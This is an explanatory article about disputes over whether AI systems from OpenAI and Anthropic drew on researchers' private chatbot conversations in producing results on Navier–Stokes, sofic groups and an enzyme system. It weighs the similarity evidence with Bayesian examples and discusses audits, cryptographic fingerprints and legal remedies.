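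By OpenAI's account, its effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August, and they could exchange messages, run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others looked for a blowup. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. People therefore steered the search, although OpenAI says that their follow-up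 prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

Buckmaster and OpenAI agree that OpenAI started only after hearing the rumour. They differ over what else may have reached the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer. He also writes that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and that he is accusing nobody. (The two sides also quarrelled over whether Alpöge could be an author of a joint paper. That dispute concerns credit and has no bearing on where the proof came from.)

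In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, or had accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. De-identification removes names and other personal details, but it would leave the mathematics in a draft intact.

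A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. This denial is much stronger and covers the August breakthrough. But the project had lasted about a year, and the sentence Smithsonian Magazine quotes does not cover Buckmaster's older prompts or any by Alpöge. The two statements are therefore consistent, and OpenAI's initial doubt still applies to the older material.

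In one of the posts collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Buckmaster also concluded from the date training began that OpenAI was admitting to using training data from after his result. This does not follow, because a developer can train a model in September on text it collected in March. The date means only that OpenAI could have included the August drafts, a possibility the company later denied.

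### How similar were the proofs?

The people involved have described the resemblance differently. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at a press briefing that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports, however, that the model's Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. After a first look at OpenAI's proof, Alpöge thought it was closer to another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published.

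All of these descriptions could be accurate, because two proofs can share Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers but differ in how they keep the force smooth. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites the two mathematicians' research. Agents with a copy of the internet could presumably have read that research while they worked. The layers therefore had a public source, but no one has identified one for the step to a smooth force, so a comparison between OpenAI's proof and the pair's drafts would have to concentrate on that step. If Alpöge is right about which proof OpenAI's resembles, this would require seeing the drafts as well as the published papers.

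The rumour may also have helped OpenAI, because anyone who hears that a famous problem has been solved has a good reason to spend more on it. Bubeck puts the cost of OpenAI's computing at several million dollars. But the rumour may have given OpenAI little other information. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it, and the people spreading it could not name a source outside OpenAI. He later learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes true, meaning that fluids always stay smooth. If OpenAI's researchers heard only that version, it pointed them towards the wrong answer and revealed no method.

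Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI knew more, because almost nobody else was working on the approach that uses a force. OpenAI says it gave every official version of the problem, including those with a force, to some group of agents. That would explain the choice of approach without a tip, and the prompts and their dates could confirm it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* criticises the company on other grounds: mathematicians consider it bad form to learn of a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish first. This objection would apply even if OpenAI had never stored any of the pair's drafts.

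Anders Hansen's team reported on 6 October that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not match, which makes the proofs harder to compare. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, each must be compared with the drafts, because showing that the 166-page paper did not draw on them would not show the same for the code. The Irish Times reported in mid-October that leading experts found the proof difficult to read and that several research groups were still working through the paper and the code.

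### A group theorist's conversations with ChatGPT

The second complaint came from Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. For 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed a group that was not sofic, one of its ten results that month.

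Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing closely related mathematics with ChatGPT, including extensions of a method he had developed with Gábor Kun. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke at OpenAI to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. After OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom called the reply unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He argues that it dealt only with direct access.

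Thom's suspicion is technically plausible. OpenAI's training summary for Astra lists ChatGPT conversations among its sources, subject to users' settings, and Thom didn't switch off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his conversations until 29 June. His earlier conversations may therefore have been eligible, but the summary doesn't say whether they were chosen.

Thom was also surprised that Astra had taken the same route as he had, since most researchers favoured one based on quantum games. But a method's popularity among people is a poor guide to what a machine will try. A company can run many attempts along several routes and publish the one that works, and if the unpopular route is easier, the system will tend to end up using it. The ideas also had a public source: The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*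 says that the proof's decisive step builds on methods that Thom and Kun had published.

Thom does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations. He has asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial, and as of 10 September it had not publicly responded to his posts.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

The third dispute concerns biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and that the group said it had shared its findings with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre's work on the system predated Anthropic's announcement but had not been published. Anthropic denies that the discovery drew on his work.

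Unlike the mathematical cases, this one includes repeat attempts. Claude tried the task ten more times and missed the system's key feature each time. A model that had thoroughly memorised the finding would probably have produced it more often, so the failures are some evidence against recall. They do not rule it out, because a model might only occasionally reproduce a finding from a document that appeared once in its training data. Ten failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 26%.

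The failures also make the original success look less dependable. If Claude found the feature in only one of 11 runs, then either luck played a large part or the first run differed in some way, perhaps through a fuller prompt or an extra file. Comparing the records of all the runs could reveal such a difference.

### From "same method" to "used our work"

The mathematicians are suspicious largely because the system's method resembles their own. The more likely the system was to use that method anyway, the weaker this evidence is.

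Suppose 1,000 researchers have each used a company's chatbot to work on a problem that its research system later solved. The private drafts of 100 of them entered the system's training data, and those of the other 900 did not. The system uses the researcher's method in 80% of the cases where it learned from the drafts. If the method is also in well-known papers, the system might use it in 40% of the other cases. Then 80 researchers whose drafts entered the data will recognise their method, and so will 360 whose drafts did not. All 440 may find the resemblance striking, but a suspicion that the system learned from their drafts would be correct for only 80 of them, or 18%.

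Now suppose the method appears in no paper and is so unusual that the system would find it without the drafts only 5% of the time. The same 80 researchers recognise their method, but only 45 of the others do. The suspicion is now correct for 80 out of 125, or 64%. The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the method with exposure / chance of the method without it)

The two versions differ only in how easily the system could have found the method elsewhere. In the first, the system is twice as likely to produce the method with exposure as without it, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. In the second, it is 16 times as likely, so the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

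The starting odds matter as much. If the company's safeguards kept out all but one draft in a hundred, even a method that is 16 times as likely when the system has seen the draft would raise the probability of exposure to only about 14%. An outsider has no good way to estimate the starting odds, because they depend on how the company selects its data and whether it respects its users' settings. Axios reports that OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' material by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. The type of account a researcher had could therefore affect the probability of exposure more than any similarity between proofs.

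Even if the system did see the drafts, they may not have changed the outcome. The system would have used the well-known method in 40 of the 100 exposed cases without seeing the drafts. For that method, the drafts changed the outcome in only 40 of the 440 matches, or 9%. For the unusual method, they changed it in 75 of the 125 matches, or 60%. It is harder to establish that the model needed the drafts than that it trained on them.

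The general method in both mathematical disputes had already been published, so they are closer to the first version of the example than someone who knew only about the private drafts would think. The argument that a system learned from the drafts would be much stronger if it rested on an arbitrary detail, such as an unnecessary constant, odd notation or a mistake. Suppose a system that had learned from the drafts would repeat such a detail 10% of the time, and another system would produce it by chance 0.1% of the time. A single match would then raise the odds that the system had learned from the drafts from 1 to 9 (10%) to 100 to 9 (about 92%), even though most systems exposed to the drafts would not have repeated the detail. Buckmaster and Thom have pointed to a shared approach, which is weaker evidence. Alpöge's comparison with the unpublished Euler proof could become stronger if he identified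 the choices the two share and showed that the mathematics didn't require any of them.

### What could settle such a case

The most direct check would be to search the training data for the disputed drafts, but this is slow even with a court's help. Lawyers for the New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data for the newspapers' articles, and OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased evidence the lawyers had gathered, according to a court filing described in The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). Those lawyers knew the exact wording of the articles. A lemma from a private conversation would be harder to find, because it may survive only in a paraphrase written by another model, and nobody can search for the user's name once the company has removed it.

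The company would also have to keep the records. In the same lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve logs, including supposedly temporary chats and material from paying customers that it used to delete after 30 days. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, found this very worrying. The longer a company keeps conversations to resolve disputes over credit, the more private material it holds on people who have no dispute with it. A match in the data would establish that the system had been exposed to an idea, but not that the idea influenced its output. Attribution methods can only estimate that influence.

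An independent auditor could search the developer's records for the researchers' ideas without making anyone's conversations public. The auditor would need access to those records, the researchers' unpublished drafts, and specialists who could recognise the same idea in different notation. For a proof of 166 pages, that could take months of expert time. The findings would also depend on the developer handing over complete and accurate records. Developers could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their data when they train a model. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered even slightly. The auditor could then detect any later change to the records, but not data the developer had left out from the start.

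Retraining the model without the disputed data would test directly whether the drafts mattered, but it would also be the most expensive check. If the developer has saved a version of the model from before the data went in, it can restart from there, but it must still repeat the rest of the training. It must then run the search many times, because one success or failure could be chance. Suppose the original model finds the proof in 80% of its runs and the retrained one in 40%. An 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference would require about 23 runs with each model. At $3 million a run, they would cost nearly $140 million, not including the retraining. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more runs.

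If the company kept the prompts and logs from the original run, they could show when the decisive idea first appeared, which papers the agents had opened by then, and whether a person had suggested it. If an agent opened one of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and then started to build layers, that would be good evidence that the method came from a public source. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. The full logs would be harder to check, because the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them, so software would have to do most of the search. Even a complete search would not reveal whether the model learned the idea in training or thought of it itself, because in both cases the idea would appear in the logs without a source.

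Researchers have few ways to force a company to produce any of this. Audrey Im, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reviews the legal options. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas, and patents generally exclude mathematical formulas. Trade secret law may not apply if a court decides that typing a result into a chatbot gave up its secrecy. Terms of service may permit the use a researcher objects to. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against a company over a misleading privacy promise, but that would not settle who deserves credit.

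Researchers can protect themselves without the company's cooperation by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of a draft and posting it publicly with a date before they discuss the draft with a chatbot. When they later release the draft, anyone can check that it matches. This takes little effort and proves that the draft existed by that date, though not that the idea reached a model. In the Navier–Stokes case, a fingerprint would have added little on priority, since OpenAI already accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. It would have been more useful for comparing the proofs, because it would have fixed the text an auditor had to look for and protected the researchers from accusations that they adjusted their account after reading the company's proof.
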